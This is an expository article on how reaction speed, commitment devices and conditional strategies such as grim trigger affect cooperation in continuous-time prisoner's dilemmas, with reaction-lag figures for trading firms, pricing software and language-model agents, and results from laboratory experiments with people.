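# Commitment and conditional cooperation among AI agents acting in near-continuous time

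## What are commitment, conditional cooperation and near-continuous time?

Commitment and conditional cooperation can help agents with partly conflicting interests reach a result that suits them all. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own later choices that others can rely on. An agent cooperates conditionally when it cooperates only if, or only as long as, the other party does. Economists and political scientists have studied both for decades, mostly among people, firms and states. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, and many of them can observe and respond to one another far faster than people can. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys how such agents might trade, bargain and set prices, and notes that information can pass between them almost instantly. Interaction at that speed is close to continuous time, in which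 an agent may change its action at any moment instead of waiting for its turn.

Fast mutual observation had economic effects well before today's AI. In the early 1990s, US airlines gained a computerized system, ATPCO, that let them adjust fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) cites the US Department of Justice's conclusion that this made it easier for the airlines to keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to 2 billion dollars. "Cooperation" in this literature means only that the parties do better together than they would by each pursuing its own gain, so the airlines' behavior counts as cooperation even though it hurt their passengers.

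### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker added the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects apart and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. In the version that Friedman and Oprea use, each of two agents either cooperates or defects, and the pair of choices fixes what both earn:

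| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, x |
| **Agent defects** | x, 0 | y, y |

Each cell lists the agent's own payoff first, and the payoffs satisfy 20 > x > 10 > y > 0. An agent gains by defecting against a cooperator because x exceeds 10, and against a defector because y exceeds 0. Since y is below 10, both agents earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Since x is below 20, agents that take turns exploiting each other earn less on average than agents that cooperate steadily. The running example from here on is x = 18 and y = 4, one of four variants that Friedman and Oprea gave to people in a laboratory.

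With these numbers, an agent facing a cooperator earns 18 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. Against a defector, it earns 4 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two agents who reason this way get 4 each when they could have had 10. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 10 to 18 by defecting.

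Repeating the game lets an agent answer a defection with a defection, but whether this can sustain cooperation depends on how the series ends. Suppose both agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there is no later round in which to reward or punish, so both defect. In round nine, both can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating and defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. Here it leaves constant defection as the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

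People do not play like that. In the ten-round experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, most subjects cooperate early on, cooperation starts to decline around the fifth round, and it is rare after the eighth. The argument also rests on a demanding assumption, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that each player will go on expecting the other to defect next time even after a long, unbroken run of cooperation.

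Backward induction starts from the last round, so agents can't use it if they don't know which round that is. Let p be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose both agents use grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects, then defecting in every later round. An agent that keeps to this strategy gets 10 per round, for an expected total of 10/(1 − p). An agent that defects now gets 18 in this round and 4 in every later round, for an expected total of 18 + 4p/(1 − p). Keeping to grim trigger is at least as good as defecting when p is at least 4/7.

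Unfortunately, the same conditions also support many other outcomes, so we can't predict cooperation from repetition alone. The folk theorem holds that repeated play can support every feasible payoff above what each agent can secure alone, provided the agents care enough about the future. In the running example, each agent can secure 4 by always defecting. Any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both exceed 4 can therefore result from some equilibrium, and so can constant defection.

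### Promises that work and promises that fail

Cooperation can break down because agents lack information. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from what social scientists call commitment problems, in which agents cannot make credible threats or promises. The prisoner's dilemma is a commitment problem. Both sides already know all the payoffs, so talking or understanding each other better doesn't change what either would rather do.

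Suppose agent A can bind itself before agent B chooses. If A commits to cooperating whatever B does, B gets 10 by cooperating or 18 by defecting. B defects and A gets 0, which is worse than the 4 it would have had with no commitment. Now suppose A commits to cooperating if and only if B cooperates. This rules out the outcomes in which one agent exploits the other, so B chooses between 10 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. B cooperates without having made any promise or changed its character, and both agents get 10.

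All of this requires A to be bound by its commitment. If B moves first and A has merely announced that it will copy B's move, A can still defect after B cooperates and take 18 instead of 10. B expects this and defects. The encyclopedia entry discusses this sequential version under the name "farmer's dilemma", after David Hume's two farmers, who each need the other's help at harvest and both lose their crops because they don't trust each other. There, the second mover can choose any of four rules (always cooperate, always defect, copy, do the opposite), and in the only equilibrium it always defects and the first mover defects too. The copying rule would benefit both agents, but it goes unused because the second mover would want to drop it as soon as the first had cooperated.

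Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral commitments, which an agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which require the consent of several agents. They also distinguish unconditional commitments, which settle an action whatever happens, from conditional ones, which tie the action to what others do or to some event. Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make. They usually consist of taking a step that is hard to reverse, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and the rest of the industry adjusts. Unilateral conditional commitments are much harder to construct, and Dafoe and colleagues think this is probably because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral, with the legal contract as the standard case.

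The categories can overlap. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same pledge. Each pledge is unilateral and conditional, but together they would act like an unconditional joint agreement. However, some pairs of conditional pledges, such as "do what you do" and "do the opposite of what you do", leave no definite outcome.

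A commitment also needs something that makes it binding, which Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment device. They distinguish "hard" devices, which remove options (an invader who burns his own boats cannot retreat), from "soft" ones, which change the options' payoffs. A soft device for the running example could be a contract that fines any defector 9. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 9 instead of 18, and defecting against a defector yields −5 instead of 4, so cooperation is the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 8 works, provided that someone can detect the defection and collect the money. Reputation can serve a similar purpose, as can a trusted third party that decides on the agents' behalf. For software, Dafoe and colleagues add tamper-resistant hardware and "smart contracts", programs that automatically carry out an agreement's terms.

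### From rounds to continuous time

The theory uses rounds for convenience, but a shop can change a price whenever it likes, and its competitor can respond whenever it notices. In such cases, it makes sense to read the numbers in the table as flow payoffs, which an agent earns per unit of time while a given pair of actions is in force. Friedman and Oprea had pairs of people play for 60 seconds with flow payoffs, each free to switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Suppose a full minute of mutual cooperation earns each player 10. If both cooperate for 45 seconds, one then exploits the other for 3 seconds, and both defect for the last 12, the exploiter earns (45 × 10 + 3 × 18 + 12 × 4)/60 = 9.2 and the victim earns 8.3.

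The 3 seconds in that example are the victim's reaction lag. An agent's reaction lag, written τ, is the shortest time it needs to respond to another agent's action, including noticing the action, deciding what to do and putting the new action into effect. In near-continuous time, τ is positive but tiny compared with the length of the interaction. A grid divides time into equal steps, and agents can change their actions only at those steps. Friedman and Oprea treat a minute divided into more than 300 steps, each shorter than a fifth of a second, as a close approximation to continuous time for their human subjects.

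Treating an interaction with a reaction lag of τ as a repeated game whose rounds each last τ leads to a prediction of constant defection, however short the lag. Friedman and Oprea explain that the number of rounds is large but finite, so backward induction applies. The airlines' behaviour is hard to reconcile with this prediction.

### How fast machines respond

Trading firms have the shortest reaction lags on record. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports the time between a market-data message leaving the exchange and a firm's order arriving in response. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In the most active products, around ten firms respond within 2,830 nanoseconds, so the firms themselves add at most 43 nanoseconds. This fits with Global Trading's *The need for speed*, which reports that specialised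 chips have cut latency from microseconds (millionths of a second) to tens of nanoseconds. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, found that firms race to trade on the same news about once a minute in each FTSE 100 stock, and that these races most often last 5 to 10 microseconds.

Speed like this limits what a response can depend on. The price and quantity in one of Deutsche Börse's messages arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after its first bit, and the fastest firms start sending an order without waiting for them. If the rest of the message makes the order unwanted, they redirect it, before they have finished sending it, to an address where the exchange discards it.

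Pricing software is far slower. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two changed prices within the hour, one daily and two weekly. Computing speed is evidently not the limit, since off-the-shelf tools let even small sellers respond automatically to a rival's price (Brookings, *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*).

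Agents built on large language models fall in between, and their lag varies with how much they read and how long they reason. Epoch AI, a research group, timed how long several models take to begin a one-word answer with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol needed about 1.3 seconds after an input of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 17.4 seconds after 850,000. GPT-6.1 Sol needed 2.3 and 15.1 seconds. An agent that rereads the full record of its dealings before each move will therefore slow down as the record grows, unless it can reuse earlier processing. Epoch's test allowed such reuse for only about the first 2,000 tokens. Reasoning adds to the delay. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists 2.27 seconds to the first word of the answer for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, its quickest setting. Completing a whole task on a computer can take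 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement puts that model at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use.

"Machine speed" therefore covers a wide range. GPT-6 Sol at its quickest in Epoch's test is nearly half a million times slower than the leading trading firms, and slower than a person who only has to press a key. When responding requires reading tens of thousands of words first, the model is much faster than a person. Whether an interaction counts as near-continuous depends on how long the lag is relative to the whole interaction. Two language-model agents with a lag of 10 seconds can make about 60,000 successive responses in a week, but only six in a one-minute auction.

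### Quick to answer, slow to undo

Conditional cooperation works best with a short reaction lag, because the victim of a defection can then stop cooperating before it has lost much. A commitment instead requires something that the agent cannot quickly undo. The simplest commitment in the scheme of Dafoe and colleagues is a hard-to-reverse action, which a fast agent lacks. An agent that can switch within microseconds to punish a defection can also defect that quickly, so other agents can infer little from its cooperation now about what it will do next. Similarly, an order that a firm can still redirect in transit does not commit the firm.

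An agent might escape the conflict by acting quickly under a fixed rule. Similarly, the encyclopedia entry observes that agents whose intentions others can see may do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than with intentions they can revise when it is time to act. Programs are well suited to this because they follow a rule at full speed and, as Hadfield and Koh note, may be able to read one another's code before they act. But software is easy to replace, and the rule binds only if the program's owner cannot replace it just as quickly.

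## Why does quick reaction make defection less profitable?

A defector profits only until the other agent responds. In the running example, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 18 a minute instead of 10, so it gains 8 if the other agent takes a minute to respond and about 0.13 if it takes a second. Once the other agent stops cooperating, the defector earns 4 a minute instead of 10 for the rest of the interaction. A faster response therefore reduces the gain from defecting but barely changes the later loss. Whether this is enough to keep two agents cooperating depends largely on whether they know when the interaction will end.

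### Interactions with no known end

Suppose the interaction has no fixed end and both agents discount the future at a rate r, so a payoff arriving t minutes from now counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. The rate can reflect impatience or the risk that the interaction breaks off. If that risk is r per minute, the interaction lasts 1/r minutes on average, and e^(−rt) is the probability that it is still going after t minutes.

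Both agents use grim trigger. An agent that sticks to it earns 10 a minute indefinitely, which is worth 10/r. An agent that defects now earns 18 a minute during the other's reaction lag τ and 4 a minute from then on, which is worth [18(1 − e^(−rτ)) + 4e^(−rτ)]/r. Comparing the two with general payoffs x and y, grim trigger holds when

e^(−rτ) ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 8/14 = 4/7, so rτ can be at most about 0.56. The game played in rounds has the same 4/7 threshold, but for the probability p of another round instead of e^(−rτ).

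If r is the risk of a breakup, the condition means that the lag can be up to 56% of the time the interaction is expected to continue. Two language-model agents with a lag of 10 seconds can sustain cooperation if they expect to deal with each other for at least another 18 seconds. Two shops that need a week to respond must expect about 13 more days. Ordinary impatience hardly matters at these speeds. If r were only an interest rate of 5% a year, the lag could be as long as 11 years.

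The more slowly agents react to defection, the more they must value future rounds for defection to be unprofitable. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) considers agents that play in rounds and have each learned a best reply to the other. If grim trigger responds one round late, the weight an agent puts on the next round must exceed the square root of the usual threshold, which here means 0.76 instead of 0.57.

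*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) applied grim trigger in continuous time to agreements between states and likewise found that a shorter detection lag makes them easier to enforce. Lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse deal has more reason to break it. Suppose that one agent in the running example pays the other 3 a minute for as long as both cooperate. It now compares 18 from defecting with 7 from cooperating, instead of 10, and the largest rτ at which it will cooperate drops from 0.56 to 0.24. Fearon also found a drawback to making agreements enforceable. When two deals would both hold, the states can disagree over which to adopt, and the more they value the future, the longer they hold out for the one they prefer.

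Competition authorities worry about quick price adjustment for the same reason. *Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, models two firms that share a market at a high price. Either can undercut the other and take the whole market until the other adjusts its price, after which neither makes any profit. If prices stay fixed for T periods at a time, collusion requires each firm to value profit in the next period at no less than (1/2)^(1/T) times the same profit now. For monthly periods, that is 0.5 if firms can adjust every month and 0.94 if they can adjust only once a year.

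*Algorithms and Collusion* (OECD, 2017) considers the limiting case, in which every firm sees every price and the retaliation lag tends to zero. Firms can then always sustain collusion, however many of them there are. With more firms, retaliation must be faster. By the calculation that Ivaldi and colleagues use, two firms can sustain collusion up to an rτ of 0.69, but ten firms only up to 0.11, because a firm that undercuts nine others has much more to gain. The OECD acknowledges that perfect transparency and instant retaliation are strong assumptions, and that firms may fail to coordinate on collusion even when they could sustain it.

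### Interactions with a known end

Now suppose both agents know the interaction will last exactly one minute, and they care only about their total payoff. Friedman and Oprea analyse this case with cutoff strategies. An agent with cutoff s cooperates until time s unless the other defects first, in which case it defects as soon as it can react. After s it always defects. Friedman and Oprea count the minute as 1, so a cutoff of 0.9 means 54 seconds and a reaction lag of τ = 0.01 means 0.6 seconds.

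Against a partner with cutoff u, an agent does best to defect at u − τ. It then exploits its partner for one full lag, and the partner retaliates just when it would have defected anyway. If the partner means to cooperate to the end, the best cutoff is therefore 1 − τ. A partner who foresees this will switch to 1 − 2τ, to which the best reply is 1 − 3τ, and so on. With τ = 0.01, the cutoffs reach the start of the minute after 100 steps. With a lag of a microsecond, they reach it after 60 million.

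An agent gains 8τ from each step it takes, or 0.08 when τ = 0.01, but together the steps reduce both agents' payoffs from 10 to 4. This is backward induction again, and it works only if both agents optimize exactly and each can count on the other to do so.

### The small cost of cooperating to the end

In an ε-equilibrium, agents may settle for slightly less than the maximum payoff, but none can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy. The economist Roy Radner introduced the idea in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), about firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. A cartel of any duration is an ε-equilibrium if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, but when there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

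In 1986 Radner applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and Friedman and Oprea adapted that argument to short reaction lags. Suppose that the partner's cutoff is 0.9 and τ is 0.01. In the running example, an agent's payoff depends on its own cutoff as follows:

| Agent's cutoff | While both cooperate | During the reaction lag | While both defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
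| 0.89 (best reply) | 8.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 9.48 |
| 1 (never defects first) | 9.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 9.36 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.18 | 1.96 | 7.14 |

The agent that never defects first gets 0.12 less than the best possible total. Compared with the best reply, it gains 10τ from one extra lag of mutual cooperation but gives up the xτ it could have earned by exploiting its partner. It also earns nothing during the lag in which its partner exploits it, when it could have been earning y, so it loses another yτ. The net loss is (x + y − 10)τ, or 12τ in the running example.

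This expression does not depend on the partner's cutoff u, so an agent that is willing to cooperate to the end loses at most 12τ whether its partner would have defected after ten seconds or after fifty. Defecting too early can lead to a much larger loss, because each unit of time lost to mutual defection reduces the agent's payoff by 10 − y. An agent that defects immediately against a partner who would have cooperated throughout earns 5.94 less than the best reply. An agent that has no idea when its partner will defect therefore risks losing 0.12 by waiting and nearly 6 by not waiting. Friedman and Oprea proved that as the lag shrinks to zero, no fixed earlier cutoff does better than waiting, whatever the mix of cutoffs among possible partners.

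### How late would agents defect?

This argument explains why waiting is a good choice, but not how long a given pair will cooperate. To predict that, Friedman and Oprea assume that cutoffs vary between agents and that no agent uses a cutoff that does worse on average than waiting to the end. They then look for the earliest cutoff any agent would use.

An agent with that earliest cutoff always defects first. It spends one lag earning x as the exploiter, where waiting would have meant one lag earning nothing as the victim, so it gains xτ. In return it gives up 10 − y per unit of time from its own cutoff until its partner's. These balance when the average partner's cutoff comes xτ/(10 − y) later, which is 3τ in the running example. If cutoffs are spread evenly between the earliest one and the end, the average lies halfway, and so

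earliest cutoff = 1 − 2xτ/(10 − y).

Cooperation between two agents ends at whichever of their cutoffs comes first. For half of all pairs, this happens within the first 29% of the stretch between the earliest cutoff and the end. The median share of time that a pair spends cooperating is therefore

predicted cooperation = 1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y).

A lag of τ = 0.01 is roughly what Friedman and Oprea measured in their human subjects. In the running example it implies that nobody defects before 56.4 seconds and that the median pair cooperates for 95.8% of the minute. With τ = 1/8, as when the minute consists of eight steps, agents may defect from 15 seconds on, and predicted cooperation falls to 47%. The table compares all four of their payoff variants and adds the discounting threshold from above:

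| x, y | Largest rτ with no known end | Earliest cutoff, τ = 0.01 | Predicted cooperation, τ = 0.01 | Predicted cooperation, τ = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 96.7% | 58.8% |
| 18, 4 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 95.8% | 47.0% |
| 14, 8 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 90.1% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 87.3% | 0% |

The payoffs make little difference when the lag is short, but when it is long they determine whether agents cooperate at all. The payoff y matters most. Raising it from 4 to 8 reduces the loss under mutual defection from 6 to 2, so agents risk much less by ending cooperation early. For y = 8 and τ = 1/8, the formula gives a negative number, which Friedman and Oprea interpret as no cooperation.

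These predictions rest on strong assumptions. Both agents start out cooperating, have the same lag and use only cutoff strategies, so they never return to cooperation after a defection. The predictions also assume that cutoffs are spread evenly. If most cutoffs bunch towards the early end of the range, agents do better by defecting even earlier, and with enough bunching the earliest cutoff falls to zero, as in backward induction. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that they don't fully justify these restrictions and that many other ε-equilibria exist. They chose this class partly because it resembled what their subjects did, and its predictions came close to the results of later sessions with other lags. The formulas are best read as a description of how people tend to play, and other kinds of agents might settle into a different pattern.

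### Gains that speed does not shrink

This assumes flow payoffs, which accumulate at a steady rate, so an agent with half as long to exploit its partner gains half as much. But some defections yield their full gain at once. For example, an agent that holds its partner's deposit can take all of it, and a quick response won't bring it back.

Suppose that a defector can seize a lump sum L immediately, on top of the flow payoffs. With no known end and a lag close to zero, it gains L and loses 10 − y per minute from then on, so grim trigger deters it only if L is at most (10 − y)/r. In the running example, if the agents expect another minute together, grim trigger deters them from seizing sums of up to 6, but not a sum of 7, however fast they react. With a known end the problem is worse, because the value of continued cooperation falls to zero as the end approaches. A lump sum of 3 is worth seizing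 at any time in the last half-minute, and an agent that expects this has reason to defect earlier. Radner's argument doesn't help either, because what an agent can lose by waiting now includes L, which doesn't shrink with the lag.

Governments have used large, infrequent deals to break up collusion. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government bought vaccines in bulk for this purpose. A firm that undercut its rivals in one of these auctions gained more, and the rivals had to wait longer to retaliate. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, however, only the wait matters if every auction is equally large, because the future profits at risk grow along with the immediate prize. An auction that is large compared with those that follow does make undercutting more tempting. When demand swings randomly between 50% above and 50% below its average, the weight a firm must put on the next period for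 collusion to last rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the firm has to resist undercutting when demand is high.

Agents who want to cooperate can also make defection less profitable by dividing a large exchange into many small ones. If a buyer pays in a thousand instalments as the goods arrive, neither side can cheat the other out of more than about a thousandth of the total.

An agent also cannot react to a defection until it notices it, so one that can act within a millisecond but checks its partner's behaviour once an hour has a lag of up to an hour. For the same reason, *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) warns that delays between AI agents may hinder cooperation. Quick observations can also be wrong, in which case grim trigger would end cooperation over a defection that never happened.

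### Would a machine give up the last small gain?

Without a known end date, agents don't need to tolerate small losses to cooperate, because even an exact optimizer does better by cooperating whenever the lag is below the threshold. When both agents know the end date, however, one whose partner will cooperate to the end can gain 8τ points by defecting at the last moment. Friedman and Oprea paid their subjects 5 cents per point, so with a lag τ of 0.01 this gain was worth less than half a cent. A person may ignore such a small gain, but a program that computes its best reply will find it, and the theory gives the program no reason to forgo it.

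The value of the gain also depends on when the agent evaluates it. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, criticized Radner's approach on this point. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last round gains 1. If that round is a thousand rounds away and each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, the gain is worth only about 0.00004 at the start, so an agent can plan to forgo it. When the last round arrives, the gain is worth 1 again. If agents must be nearly optimal at the moment they act, with a tolerance below 1, the only equilibrium is constant defection.

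This objection has less force when the lag is short. Shortening the lag reduces the gain from defecting at the end, whereas lengthening the game only postpones it. Without discounting, that gain in the running example is 0.08 whether the agent evaluates it at the start or with half a second to go. It is still large relative to the agent's remaining earnings near the end, since the agent would earn 0.18 over the final lag instead of 0.10. An agent that tolerates a fixed loss of this size will cooperate to the end, but one that tolerates losing only a fixed percentage of its remaining earnings will defect shortly before the end.

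An outside penalty could replace the missing tolerance. Mailath and colleagues show that an ε-equilibrium without randomization is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original's by at most ε/2. In the one-shot version of the running example, a contract had to fine defectors more than 8 to make cooperation worthwhile. In the one-minute version with τ = 0.01, a fine just above 0.08 for defecting first is enough to keep an exact optimizer cooperating with a partner who does the same. Fast reaction therefore cuts the required fine by a factor of a hundred in this example, although constant defection remains an equilibrium. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) finds that where actions can vary gradually, as prices do, very small tolerances support full cooperation until very near the end.

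Uncertainty can also keep exact optimizers cooperating. Backward induction requires that both agents know the end date, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible, along with nearly every other outcome that gives each agent at least what it can secure alone. Friedman and Oprea describe a related model by David Kreps and colleagues, in which slight doubt about the other player's type has a similar effect. Two programs that cannot inspect each other will usually have such doubts. The platform's operator can add to them by ending each interaction at a random time, which restores the discounting threshold and requires no tolerance from either agent.

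## How much does reaction speed raise cooperation among people?

To test the effect of reaction speed, Friedman and Oprea had undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play three versions of their one-minute prisoner's dilemma. Each version used all four payoff variants in the table above. In the continuous version, players saw each other's switches within a twentieth of a second. In the eight-step version, only the action in force at the end of each 7.5-second step counted, and players saw each other's choices only then. In the one-shot version, only the action in force at the end of the minute counted. The software picked the starting actions at random and gave each player a new anonymous partner after every game.

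Each session had 32 games. Behaviour settled after about 12, so the medians below come from the last 20. They give the share of time that a pair spent in mutual cooperation:

| x, y | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18, 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14, 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

Payoffs had little effect on cooperation in continuous time but a large effect in the eight-step games, as the cutoff formulas imply. The formulas' largest error is for the eight-step game with x = 14 and y = 4, where they predict 59% cooperation and the median pair cooperated 75% of the time. Pairs also varied widely. In continuous time, about a third of pairs cooperated less than 80% of the time. In the eight-step games, about a third cooperated at least 75% of the time, while a larger group never cooperated.

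### Inside the minute

The software set the starting actions, so three-quarters of the continuous games began with at least one player defecting. Of these pairs, 95% eventually reached mutual cooperation, and the median pair took 2.89 seconds. Typically one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later. If the other player didn't follow, the first could switch back to defection after losing less than a cent.

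Once established, cooperation usually lasted almost to the end of the game. More than 75% of pairs cooperated until 5 seconds before the end, and more than half until the last second, when cooperation collapsed. Players experienced no break in mutual cooperation in nearly half of all cases and a single break in another 30%, typically with about 2.4 seconds left. The median response to a defection took 0.621 seconds, about 1% of the game's length.

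Players were far more forgiving than grim trigger. When someone defected before the last 10 seconds, the same player soon returned to cooperation in 82% of cases, and in another 16% the victim offered to resume by briefly cooperating. The pair stayed in defection in only 1.7% of cases. Friedman and Oprea interpret some of the early defections as tests of whether the partner was paying attention. They point out that the mathematician John Nash had expected such defections in the early 1950s. For a game of 100 rounds, he predicted something close to grim trigger, with a few "sallies" along the way and "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

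### From two steps to sixty

To test their formulas on new data, Friedman and Oprea ran three more sessions in which they divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps. The payoffs were those of the running example, x = 18 and y = 4, for which the formula predicts that the median pair cooperates for a share 1 − 4.24/n of a game with n steps:

| Steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
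| Shortest reaction lag | 30 s | 15 s | 7.5 s | 4 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Predicted cooperation | 0% | 0% | 47% | 72% | 86% | 93% |

Cooperation stayed low with two or four steps. With more steps, it rose almost linearly as the lag shrank, and with one-second steps it came close to the continuous-time level. The median cooperation rates and the median times of last mutual cooperation were close to the predictions, some above and some below. This is strong evidence that the lag itself affects cooperation, because the same people played all six versions for the same payoffs.

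### Fixed and random endings

A game that ends at a random time should produce more cooperation than one with a known end, because a random end rules out backward induction. Dal Bó's 2005 experiment found this in short games played in rounds. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison at the University of Bologna with players who could switch actions every 0.16 seconds. Each player earned 1 a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, the defector gained 2 a second and the cooperator lost 2. Games lasted 20 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average. Those with a random end had a small, constant chance of ending after every 0.16 seconds. Each person played 23 games, each with a different partner.

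| Length | Fixed ending: mean (median) | Random ending: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

These figures measure how long each player cooperated, whether or not the partner did, and they include the early games. From the 13th game on, the median cooperation rate in the 60-second games with a fixed ending was 91%, which matches the Santa Cruz results despite different payoffs and procedures.

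In long games, cooperation was the same whether the ending was fixed or random, but in short games a fixed ending produced more cooperation. If fast reactions only prevented backward induction, cooperation should have been equal under both endings. Incentives can't explain the gap in short games either, because Bigoni and colleagues estimate that players who need a second to react can sustain cooperation in any randomly ending game expected to last more than 2 seconds.

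Their explanation is that players learned more slowly when the ending was random. In every version, between 25% and 41% of players started with strategies that amount to constant defection. By the last five games this share had fallen to between 1% and 7%, except in the short random games, where it was still 15%. In those games, a player who defected from the start could exploit a conditional cooperator for about 1.6 seconds and earn roughly 3.2, an amount that two cooperators would each need 3.2 seconds to earn. About 15% of games with a random ending finish sooner than that when the average length is 20 seconds, compared with 5% when it is 60 seconds. Cooperation still earned more on average, but players in the short random games saw more misleading evidence about it.

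Bigoni and colleagues ran a fifth version to test whether cooperation was lower in the short random games mainly because players did not know each game's length or because the length varied from game to game. They reused the lengths that had come up in those games, but told players each length in advance. Mean cooperation was 57.1%, roughly midway between the two original short versions. They conclude that not knowing the length reduced cooperation more than the variation did. That conclusion depends on adjusting for differences between participants, since in the raw averages the variation accounts for slightly more of the gap.

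Players also learned to defect later. In the 60-second games with a fixed ending, cooperation broke down for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds before the end in the last five. In experiments with rounds, players usually learn to defect earlier, as backward induction would suggest. Bigoni and colleagues see a possible parallel in two English Channel ferry companies that raised their prices substantially when the coming tunnel was about to limit how long they would compete. The companies may have had other reasons, such as less fear that a regulator would bother to intervene.

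### Taking the reaction lag away

People need time to react, so none of these experiments shows what happens at a lag of exactly zero. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, removed the lag and then reintroduced it gradually. Calford's doctoral thesis (2016) contains an earlier version of the study with the full design.

Two players each decide when to enter a market. If they enter together, both earn most by doing so 40% of the way through the game. A player who enters first earns more, at the other's expense, until the other enters. Players naturally take about half a second to react. To remove this lag in some sessions, the software froze the game clock for five seconds whenever someone entered, and counted the two entries as simultaneous if the other player entered during the freeze. In other sessions the clock kept running, so the lag remained.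 Those games lasted 10, 60 or 280 seconds, to vary how much of the game the lag took up.

Exact equilibrium theory predicts that with any lag, however short, both players enter immediately, because each wants to enter just before the other. With no lag, neither can enter before the other, and any shared entry time up to the 40% mark is an equilibrium. Only waiting until 40% survives when players repeatedly rule out strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

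In a version with 16 possible entry times, four seconds apart, nearly everyone entered immediately, as predicted. With the clock frozen, nearly everyone waited until about 40%. The games with a natural lag fell in between:

| Game | Lag as share of game | Exact equilibrium entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 0% | 18.8% |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 0% | 32.5% |
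| Clock frozen | 0 | 0% to 40% | 39.2% |

The exact theory is therefore right at both extremes, but in between it predicts a sudden jump, whereas people changed their behaviour gradually. An ε-equilibrium allows late entry once the lag is short enough, but it also allows entry at any earlier time, so it doesn't explain the gradual change either.

Calford and Oprea attribute it to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know what the other will do. An exact equilibrium assumes that they do know. The prisoner's dilemma shows how such doubt can work. Suppose that an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to defect right now or to cooperate until the end, and that a time R remains. Cooperating to the end earns 10R against a cooperator and y(R − τ) against a defector. Defecting now earns xτ + y(R − τ) and yR respectively. Cooperating is the better bet as long as

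R > xτ/(10 − y),

which is 3τ in the running example. With a lag of half a second, an agent should defect 1.5 seconds before the end, at 58.5 seconds. The median pair in the experiment of Friedman and Oprea last cooperated at 58.4 seconds. In the eight-step game, the rule gives 62.5% of the way through, which is exactly the observed median. The fit is looser for other payoffs, with errors of up to about two seconds in continuous time.

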